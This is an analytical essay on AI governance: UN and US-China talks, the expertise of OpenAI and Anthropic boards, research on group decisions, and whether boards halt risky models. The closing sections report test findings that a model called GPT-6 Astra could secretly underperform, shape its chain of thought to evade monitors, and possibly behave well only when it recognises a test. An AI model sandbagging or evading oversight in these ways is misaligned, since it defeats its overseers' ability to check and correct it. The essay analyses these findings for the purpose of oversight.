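The Security Council first met to discuss AI in 2023. On 23 September 2026 it heard from Amodei, Altman, Bengio and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. Altman said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that France called for an international framework and that China's ambassador wanted stronger regulation and ways to respond to emergencies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and said countries should build their own expertise and share best practices. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

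The General Assembly has also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. All member states can take part, so countries without frontier developers have a voice, but their citizens do not have the direct voice that a global citizens' assembly would give them. The Dialogue cannot make binding rules and does not cover military AI.

Washington and Beijing have been more willing to talk to each other. They held their first official dialogue on AI under this arrangement in September, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced further talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them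 an "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, said in November that either country should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. He also expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

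A Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, said the United States and China still had to settle which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what to do if somebody failed to report. They would first need a common definition of a serious risk. Without one, an American official might see a model's escape from a test environment as an emergency while a Chinese official saw it as a company's internal problem, or the reverse.

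The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the next session was due on 27 November. It is unclear what, if anything, the session achieved. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed a more ambitious subject in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece for the Chinese business publication 财新网. He wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would move the talks from reporting accidents to preventing them.

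Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned only preventing safety risks and keeping AI under human control, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is unclear how much the two leaders agreed on, and nobody has explained how either side would check the other's compliance. The understanding covers military uses of AI and does not limit how capable a model may become.

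### China's suspicion

China says it wants international rules, but it is wary of limits that might preserve an American lead. In 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

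From Beijing's point of view, the United States has already imposed an AI slowdown on China alone. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it announced new limits on remote access to them. 蕭 reports in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑* that China's Commerce Ministry described those rules as an attempt to suppress the country's AI development. The restrictions have slowed work on some Chinese models, according to Gulf News.

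These complaints are about export controls, but the suspicion could easily extend to a proposal for both countries to slow down. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there. Amodei, the best-known American advocate of slowing down, argued in 2025 for strict chip controls to preserve that lead. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether Amodei wants to make the race safer or to ensure that America wins it.

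Whether an international limit on AI would favour the United States or China depends on its design. Freezing each country at its present level would favour the United States, but an equal cap on capability would restrict American companies first and give Chinese ones time to catch up. China would have more reason to trust a cap if the United States let Chinese or neutral inspectors into its data centres, which it has not offered to do.

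### Slow, weak and open to a veto?

International institutions can take a long time to create, as critics say, but governments can sometimes speed up an agreement by narrowing it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on nuclear tests for years without agreeing on inspections. In July 1963 they dropped underground tests, the hardest to detect from abroad, and finished a treaty in less than two weeks, though the two superpowers went on testing underground for decades. Governments could agree on AI as quickly if they started with something easy to check, such as declaring their largest data centres.

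Weak enforcement is a more serious problem. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned an entire class of weapons but did not provide for inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after signing it. Even with inspectors, violations can go undetected. The IAEA regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s while the government pursued a bomb elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered the full programme only after the Gulf War of 1991, and the agency later obtained wider rights of access from many countries. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness.

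The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, worked much better. Countries signed it in 1987, just over two years after scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. It restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, and members later created a fund to help poorer countries comply. Members can also tighten many of the limits by a two-thirds vote, without a new treaty. A few companies made most of the chemicals, much as a few companies make advanced AI chips. But the chemical companies could develop and sell substitutes, whereas an AI developer that gives up a more capable model has nothing equivalent to offer its customers.

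Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, which include the United States and China, can veto a binding resolution. In 1946 the United States proposed placing dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, with no veto over punishments. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. If an AI regulator relied on the Council to punish violations, a permanent member could veto any punishment of itself or an ally.

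Great powers can avoid the Council by dealing with each other directly. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, and together they eliminated 2,692 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. By then both countries had been without most of these weapons for three decades and needed time to build new ones. But a country that left an AI treaty with its data centres intact could begin a large training run the next day.

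## Can a small board cover the expertise needed?

A company board, a regulator and a treaty inspectorate would all have to understand the same evidence about a model before making a decision, and boards have the fewest people to do it. Anthropic's board has seven directors, two of whom make up its safety and risk committee. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) appears to have five members, all part-time.

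### What a release decision requires

Suppose a company wants to release a model that is good at finding software flaws and can answer detailed questions about growing viruses. Whoever approves the release needs answers from at least seven fields:

- Machine learning: did the tests bring out everything the model can do, or did it do worse because it recognised a test?
- Security: could criminals use the model to break into computers, and could anybody steal the model itself?
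- Biology: would its advice get an amateur past a step that usually defeats amateurs, or only repeat a textbook?
- Law: what must the company report, and who could sue it?
- Ethics: how much benefit to patients would justify a small chance of an epidemic?
- Economics: what would a delay cost, and whose work would the model replace?
- Effects on society: what happens when millions of people, some of them children, rely on it for advice?

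Directors don't have to run the tests, but they need to know enough to notice a weak answer. Answers from different fields also depend on one another. A biologist may be content with a release because a filter blocks dangerous questions, without knowing that the company's security staff expect attackers to get past the filter within a week.

### Who sits where

When OpenAI made the SSC independent of management in September 2024, it had four members: Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, a former Sony general counsel (Fortune, 2024). The committee still had four members in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Christiano joined in September 2026, bringing it to five if nobody else has joined or left.

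The table matches the members of each body to the seven fields, based on their published career histories. OpenAI's two boards have 11 people between them.

| Field | SSC (5) | OpenAI's two boards (11) | Anthropic's board (7) | Long-Term Benefit Trust (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Kolter, Christiano | Kolter, Christiano | Dario Amodei | Nobody |
| Security | Nakasone | Nakasone | Nobody | Fontaine (national security) |
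| Biology | Nobody | Desmond-Hellmann | Narasimhan; Dario Amodei by training | Shah (global health) |
| Law | Seligman | Seligman; Ogunlesi by training | Nobody | Nobody |
| Ethics | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Economics | Nobody | Bankers and investors, no economist | Finance only (Liddell, Razavi) | Bernanke |
| Effects on society | Nobody | Desmond-Hellmann (public health) | Narasimhan (public health) | Shah (public health) |

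The SSC has no biologist, although biological weapons are one of the main dangers that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a cancer doctor who once led drug development at the biotechnology company Genentech, sits on both of OpenAI's boards but apparently not on the committee. OpenAI could add her, but biology covers many specialities, and she would be a cancer specialist judging questions about viruses.

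The only AI researcher on Anthropic's board is Dario Amodei, the chief executive it supervises. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee come from other fields. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic, so he has long experience of deciding when evidence of safety is good enough. Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper before he worked in the White House (Anthropic, 2026). If engineers disagree about whether a model could escape its test environment, both men will have to rely on someone else's judgment.

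Anthropic told investors that it intends the Trust to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. None of the four trustees in place in late October 2026 had made a career in AI safety. The newest, Christopher Stubbs, comes closest because he has written about why research done with AI can be hard to reproduce (UA.News, *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*). He is a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating (CNA, *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*). After reading the share-offering documents, thezvi concluded that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

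The Trust also lost its lawyer when Cuéllar stepped down to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, according to the company. The Trust's main job is to choose directors, so its lack of AI expertise matters more for judging which candidates could interpret test results than for interpreting the results itself.

Careers are a rough guide to what people know. Kreps co-founded the data software company Confluent, and D'Angelo was Facebook's chief technology officer before he started Quora. Both can probably follow a technical argument better than you would guess from the table. The empty ethics row may also matter less than the others, because people can have good moral judgement without a philosophy degree but can't learn virology from a briefing paper.

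### Would a bigger board help?

Research on ordinary companies gives some reason for caution about adding directors to fill every gap in expertise. Yermack (1996), in *Higher Market Valuation of Companies with a Small Board of Directors*, studied 452 large American industrial companies between 1984 and 1991. He measured their value by Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Companies with smaller boards were worth more, even after he allowed for size, industry and growth prospects, and most of the decline in value occurred between small and medium-sized boards. Chief executives with smaller boards also had more reason to fear dismissal for poor results. The usual explanation is that in a large group each director speaks less, prepares less and leaves awkward questions to others.

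Later work complicated this finding. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards: Does One Size Fit All?*, found that company value fell with board size at simple companies but rose with it at complex ones, which need more advice. Wintoki, Linck and Netter (2012), in *Endogeneity and the Dynamics of Internal Corporate Governance*, suspected that board structure and performance affect each other. When they studied 6,000 companies from 1991 to 2003 using a method designed to separate the two effects, the effect of board structure on performance disappeared.

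German law offers something closer to an experiment, because it requires companies to have larger supervisory boards once they pass certain numbers of employees. In *Does Board Size Matter?*, Jenter, Schmid and Urban compared companies just above and just below these thresholds and found that larger boards made companies less profitable and less valuable. But the smallest board these rules allow has 12 members, more than either OpenAI or Anthropic has. So the German result counts against a board of 16, but not against expanding a safety committee from two members to five.

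All of these studies measure financial results, and a board that ignored harm to outsiders might still raise its company's value. The studies therefore can't show how many directors a board needs to recognise a dangerous model.

Coles and colleagues also found some evidence that companies that spend heavily on research did better with more insiders on the board. OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. When it created the SSC in May 2024, the members included Altman, the chief scientist, and the heads of preparedness, alignment science and security, according to CIO Dive. The version created that September had none of them, which made the committee more independent of management but removed most of the people who knew the models best. Appointing Christiano, who knows the field and no longer works for the company, restores some of that knowledge without giving up the independence.

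### What experts did for banks

Banks are a useful comparison because their directors also supervise risks that only specialists fully understand, and the 2008 financial crisis tested many banks at once. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored about 70 large American bank groups on risk management. The score included whether the chief risk officer was among the best-paid executives, whether directors on the risk committee had banking experience, and how often the committee met. Banks with high scores before the crisis had fewer bad loans and smaller extreme losses during it.

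Expert directors had the opposite effect in another study. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. These directors may have understood complicated securities well enough to be comfortable with them.

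The two results are compatible because the first study's index mostly measures whether somebody inside the bank has the rank and independence to challenge a risky business, while the second study counts experts on the board whatever their outlook. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* that banks did better in the crisis if the chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive. This suggests that an AI company may gain less from adding another machine learning professor to its board than from having a risk officer who reports to the board.

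### When only one member knows

If a five-person committee covers five fields, most of the important facts are each known to only one member. Groups are bad at using such facts. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose one of three candidates for student president. When every student had all the facts, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. In another version, each student saw all of the best candidate's faults but only some of his merits, though each group still had every fact between them. These groups mostly discussed what everyone already knew, and only 24 per cent chose him.

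Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies covering 3,189 groups and found that groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Medically trained teams have the same problem. In *Decision Making of Clinical Teams* (Christensen, Larson and colleagues, 2000), members of hospital teams watched slightly different videos of the same patient. The teams misdiagnosed the patient more often when the decisive symptom appeared in only one video.

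Unlike these groups, boards can ask for more evidence. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified in May 2026 that, besides formally requesting a delay twice, the SSC had on many occasions delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. Directors also work together for years and learn who knows what. Stewart and Stasser (1995) found that groups mentioned more of the facts scattered among their members when everyone knew each member's area of expertise.

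Disagreement helps too. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) studied 135 groups of three, and those whose members began with different preferences found the right answer more often, even when no member had initially preferred it. A chair can apply both findings by asking each specialist to speak on their own field before anyone gives an opinion on the release.

### What five votes are worth

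There is also a mathematical argument for committees. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed what happens when people vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Suppose that *n* people, an odd number, vote independently, and each is right with probability *p*. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every *k* from (n + 1)/2 to n,

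where *k* is the number of people who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick them. For five directors who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the sum has three terms:

- exactly three are right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
- exactly four are right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- all five are right: 0.6⁵ = 0.078

The total is 0.683, so the majority is right 68 per cent of the time. With nine such directors, it is right 73 per cent of the time, and with enough of them it would almost never be wrong.

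The theorem implies that adding members makes a majority less likely to be right when each member is more often wrong than right. If each is right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of five is right only 32 per cent of the time, and a majority of nine 27 per cent. Directors could easily be wrong more often than right on a technical question if the test report in front of them were misleading.

Independence is the assumption boards are most likely to break. Directors who trained in the same field, or who read the same briefing from management, tend to make the same mistakes. In a simple example, members follow a shared source in half of all decisions and judge independently in the other half, and both the source and each member are right 60 per cent of the time. A board of five is then right 64 per cent of the time, and a board of nine 67 per cent. However many more members join, the board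 cannot pass 80 per cent, because they do not correct the shared source when it is wrong. A second source of information would therefore improve such a board's decisions more than several extra directors would.

Majority voting can also waste an expert's knowledge. Suppose a biologist is right 90 per cent of the time about a virus, and four colleagues are each right 55 per cent of the time. A majority of the five is right 72 per cent of the time, so the committee would do much better to let the biologist decide. In general, the best rule gives each member's vote a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the member's probability of being right (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982). In this example, the biologist's weight exceeds the other four members' combined weight. A real committee doesn't know these probabilities, and the biologist has no such advantage on the committee's other questions.

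Condorcet's majority rule also treats approving a dangerous model and blocking a safe one as equally bad. A committee worried about catastrophe might let any single member block a release. If each of five independent members judges correctly 60 per cent of the time, at least one will object to a dangerous model 99 per cent of the time, but at least one will also object to a safe model 92 per cent of the time. A committee that blocks nearly every release will soon either lose its veto or put the company out of business. Individual vetoes therefore make sense only for members who are rarely wrong about the matters they can veto.

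### Does diversity beat ability?

A better-known argument is that a mixed group can outperform a group of the best individuals. Hong and Page (2004) tested this with a computer simulation in *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*. They arranged 2,000 random values between 0 and 100 in a circle, and each simulated problem solver searched for a high one. Each solver had three step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11. It moved ahead by one of those steps whenever that led to a higher value, and stopped when none did. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped.

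Groups of ten solvers chosen at random scored about 94.5 on average, while groups of the ten best individuals scored about 92.6. The best solvers used similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page also offered a theorem that, under certain conditions, a randomly chosen group will almost certainly beat a group of the best individuals.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that the theorem was false as stated and argued that, once repaired, it was trivial because its assumptions already contained its conclusion. One condition is that wherever a solver gets stuck, some other type of solver can improve on the result, so a random group large enough to contain every type can't fail. The "best" group comes from so large a pool that the group's members are all copies of a single solver, which sometimes does get stuck.

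Thompson's criticism of the theorem is convincing, but it does not overturn the simulation's results. She attributed those to randomness, and Singer (2019) replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* that groups selected for diversity also do well. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) then found in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* that the result depends on the problem. When values changed more smoothly around the circle, so that skill on one problem carried over to the next, groups of the best individuals could do better.

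A simpler reason the simulation is a poor guide to boards is that every simulated solver can recognise a better answer once one is found, because a better answer is just a higher number. A director who knows no virology can't tell whether a colleague's new objection on the subject improves the board's decision. Diversity helps a board when members notice different dangers, but somebody still has to judge whether each danger is real.

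### Borrowing expertise

Defenders of small boards reply that directors don't need to know everything. An airline's directors can't certify an engine, so they rely on people who can. This is a good argument if the directors have their own experts, but a weaker one if every expert reports to the executives who want to release the model.

There is little evidence of such support at OpenAI, although the company has to give the Foundation staff and resources. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026 and had announced people to run its grants and general operations, but none to help the SSC. In September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The company's support agreement with the Foundation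 is secret, so the committee may have help that outsiders can't see. If it doesn't, its members depend on the same company staff who prepared the case for release.

A board can also draw on the expertise of internal auditors, who work for the company but report to directors. They check whether staff did what the safety framework requires. Schuett argued for internal audit teams in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), partly because boards otherwise have no independent source of information inside the company. Few developers had promised such a team by 2025. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks and gave seven of them zero for internal audit. On a separate measure, for having a senior risk officer, Anthropic scored 75 per cent because it alone described the role in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar role.

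The median company scored 20 per cent for risk governance overall. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 75 per cent, a larger gap than in any of the other three areas. For the analysis of risks, copying would have raised the median from 17 to only 39 per cent, because no company does that part well yet. So companies could improve their governance quickly by copying one another. The Accord's deadlines for internal teams and outside auditors should raise the scores if companies publish what they set up.

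### Ethics boards and advisory councils

Companies have also tried panels of outside advisers. In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council with eight members, who were to meet four times that year. One of them was Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her appointment because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

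Nine days is too short to tell whether the council's advice would have been good. But the episode shows that a panel is fragile when the company appoints it, can abolish it at will and hasn't agreed with anyone beforehand on who should belong.

The ethics board at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, lasted longer. In 2019 it advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards, in response to a school shooting in Texas, Axon announced it would develop such drones to protect schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

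Axon's advisers had the right expertise, but their vote did not stop the announcement. Their resignations worked because they were public and embarrassing, but advisers can resign only once. An advisory council can therefore fill gaps in a board's knowledge, but only if the directors want to hear from it. Outside evaluators have the same weakness if they report to management. A board could fix that by hiring some evaluators itself.

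### How regulators find experts

Regulators often have small boards too. The five commissioners who run the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission don't personally cover metallurgy, earthquakes and human error. They rely on their staff, who numbered about 2,800 in 2024, and on an advisory committee of outside specialists that reports to them directly. The commission is no larger than the SSC, so the difference in expertise between the two comes almost entirely from their staff and advisers.

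Knowledgeable staff can also judge outside advice. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared votes by the advisory committees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the agency's decisions between 2008 and 2015. The FDA disagreed with its advisers 22 per cent of the time, and in three-quarters of those cases it was stricter. A board without staff has little basis for overruling an expert, whether to be stricter or more lenient.

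AI regulators are far from this position. The American testing body is too small, and the members of the European Commission's scientific panel have other jobs. Companies can usually offer specialists more money and better access to unreleased models. Leading specialists are so scarce that the SSC's recruitment of Christiano was partly a loss to the American government.

For now, a frontier company has far more expertise than any regulator, but its board may have less expert help than a regulator's leaders would. Giving a board five analysts of its own would be much quicker than building an agency, and would cost little compared with the billions these companies spend on computing. The analysts would need the right to speak to any engineer, and protection from dismissal by the executives whose work they check.

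### What would settle the question

OpenAI could partly answer this question by publishing a few numbers. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to disclose the SSC's funding, personnel and access to OpenAI's technology, in figures that outsiders can compare from year to year. Figures on how often the committee commissioned its own analysis, and how often that analysis changed a decision, would also help. Christiano seems to favour this kind of test. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that the world should judge OpenAI and other developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

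Researchers could go further with an experiment. They could take the evidence files from past releases and plant a serious flaw in some of them, such as a virology test whose answers the model had already seen in training. They would give the files to safety committees working alone, committees with a few analysts of their own, and government evaluators, then count how many flaws each group found and how many sound models it wrongly held back. If committees with analysts did about as well as the evaluators, a board's size would be a poor argument against letting it decide. If those committees missed flaws that the evaluators caught, replacing directors would not be enough, and the technical judgement would have to come from outside the company.

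## Will a board stop a model when stopping is costly?

A committee with good analysts could recognise a dangerous model and still let the company release it, because a company that stops a release can lose customers, staff and much of its value. Directors show their independence when they refuse what executives badly want. OpenAI's directors clearly defied their chief executive once, in November 2023, but he prevailed. Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have held back several models and training runs, but there is no public proof that directors forced any of these decisions on unwilling executives.

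### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo; Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

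OpenAI's directors formally had all the power they needed. The nonprofit they ran controlled the company that built the models, and they chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no board seat or vote. OpenAI had advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

But Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use its existing technology. Within three days it had offered Altman his own laboratory, with room for colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever changed his mind and signed it. Mira Murati, whom the board had briefly made chief executive, also signed, although she later testified that Altman had "undermined"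 her and did not always tell the truth.

Many employees also had money at stake. Investors had been about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale now looked doubtful. Some investors considered suing the board, but a lawsuit would have given them much less leverage than the staff had by threatening to leave.

Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. The old board had weakened its position by telling staff very little about its reasons and giving Microsoft almost no warning, and it might have held out longer if it had prepared better.

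The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board would stop a model than people often assume. A law firm that investigated for the new board concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal had come from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Delaying one model also threatens employees much less than removing a popular leader does. But a board relies on its power to dismiss the chief executive to enforce all its other orders. If directors can't use that power, an executive has less to fear from ignoring their smaller orders.

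### Toner and McCauley's conclusion

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that they had once hoped OpenAI's unusual structure would let it govern itself, but now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They wanted governments to regulate. McCauley gave another reason in video testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, saying that the directors had not been confident they were well enough informed to make decisions, according to Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud*.

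Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist within days. They rejected the former directors' account, pointed to the law firm's findings and said they had found Altman forthcoming. Their reply concerns whether the board was right to dismiss him. It does little to answer the larger argument, because the board was legally entitled to dismiss him whatever its reasons, and staff and a commercial partner still reversed the decision.

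A better reply is that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can now delay a model without dismissing anybody, so directors who object to a release can take a much smaller step than their predecessors did. Toner and McCauley were also generalising from a single company. However, rivals are eager to hire employees from every frontier developer, and most of these employees own shares that would lose value if their company fell behind.

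### Two requests for delay

The best evidence against Toner and McCauley is Kolter's sworn testimony at the Musk trial that the SSC had twice asked for a model to be delayed and had met no pushback. He described a committee that uses its powers, though he spoke of requests, not orders.

Not For Private Gain found his testimony encouraging but noted that the public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays. A week's delay to a minor model would cost OpenAI little, while six months' delay to its flagship could cost billions. The lack of pushback might mean that executives accept the committee's authority, or that they already wanted more time. Only the first would tell us much about what happens when executives and the committee disagree.

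### Who ordered the pauses?

The companies made more expensive decisions later in 2026. The table sets out what they have said about who made them.

| Decision | Who explained it | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the July attack on Hugging Face | The company, in an unsigned statement | Unknown |
| OpenAI holds back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August | The company, in unsigned statements | Unknown |
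| Anthropic pauses some riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks in the summer | The company | Unknown |
| OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | The company | Unknown |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems | Unknown, though executives seem likelier than directors |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model from November to January | Dario Amodei, its chief executive | Unknown whether the board voted |

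OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" after the company stopped models from running code in its research clusters and checked each project separately before letting it resume. The new monitoring alone used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitored. This is real restraint, but the statement credits it only to "we", which could mean the SSC, Altman or a group of senior engineers.

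OpenAI's Preparedness Framework suggests that executives decided, because it leaves such decisions to them and gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversight. Even if executives made every decision, the directors may have influenced them, since an executive who expects the committee to object has a reason to stop a model before it does.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra had an obvious commercial cost. Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that it came a day before the company's annual developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Investors had also begun to react badly to talk of safety problems, so OpenAI is less likely to have shelved the model for publicity.

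Still, this was a relatively easy decision. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it told users about its work, Jain said in a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Customers dislike those faults too. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, and OpenAI planned to build later versions from the same underlying model, so it gave up one release and kept most of the investment. The decision would be harder if customers loved the model and it was dangerous mainly to other people.

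### Clearing GPT-6 Astra

The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September came closer to that test. On 6 August, OpenAI had concluded that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in the model, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). No earlier OpenAI model had reached that level. The company slowed Astra's development, as its framework required, and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

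A model counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that settled the rating. During a test of its ability to exploit known flaws in browser software, Astra found and used two that nobody had reported. In another test, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a single file. However, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a critical review on LessWrong, reports that the outside testing company Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets.

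OpenAI's framework, last revised in April 2025, did not specify safeguards for Critical models, because the company had intended to add them before a model reached that level. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI rated Astra Critical before adding them. Staff therefore designed the safeguards while the model was waiting for release, and OpenAI judged them by the framework's general test of whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A director who wanted to block the release could not point to a requirement that Astra had failed.

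The evidence on monitoring was also incomplete. Developers check a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor this way than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI told each model to deliberately answer questions about dangerous subjects badly and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught Sol nearly every time but Astra less than 11 per cent of the time. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

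The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. Astra could do much more reasoning without writing anything down, and when asked to control what its chain of thought looked like, it succeeded 93 per cent of the time, against 48 per cent for Sol. But with limited time, AISI could not complete its tests of Astra on long tasks with tools, and it made "no claims about the overall monitorability of the model".

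Rodriguez (2026) put this more strongly in a podcast episode for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, saying that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. The system card supports a narrower claim, that AISI could not establish how well monitoring would work. Even so, OpenAI could have waited for AISI to finish its tests but chose not to.

OpenAI had reasons for going ahead. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had ordered the model to misbehave. Monitors that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly all attempted sabotage. OpenAI also set up tempting targets outside the assigned task to see whether models would attack them. Sol tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. The LessWrong review argues that a score of zero may be a bad sign, because a model that recognises a trap will behave well in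 it. According to the same review, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the US government had tested Astra and not asked for changes.

The company also limited what the product could do. The standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, such as writing a working demonstration of an attack, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first only a small group of testers could use those abilities, and more defenders were to get access later. OpenAI accepted that these restrictions would prevent some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A second system monitors Astra's reasoning and actions when Astra uses tools, and can stop the task. These measures made Astra more expensive to run and less useful to some customers, so profit was not OpenAI's only consideration.

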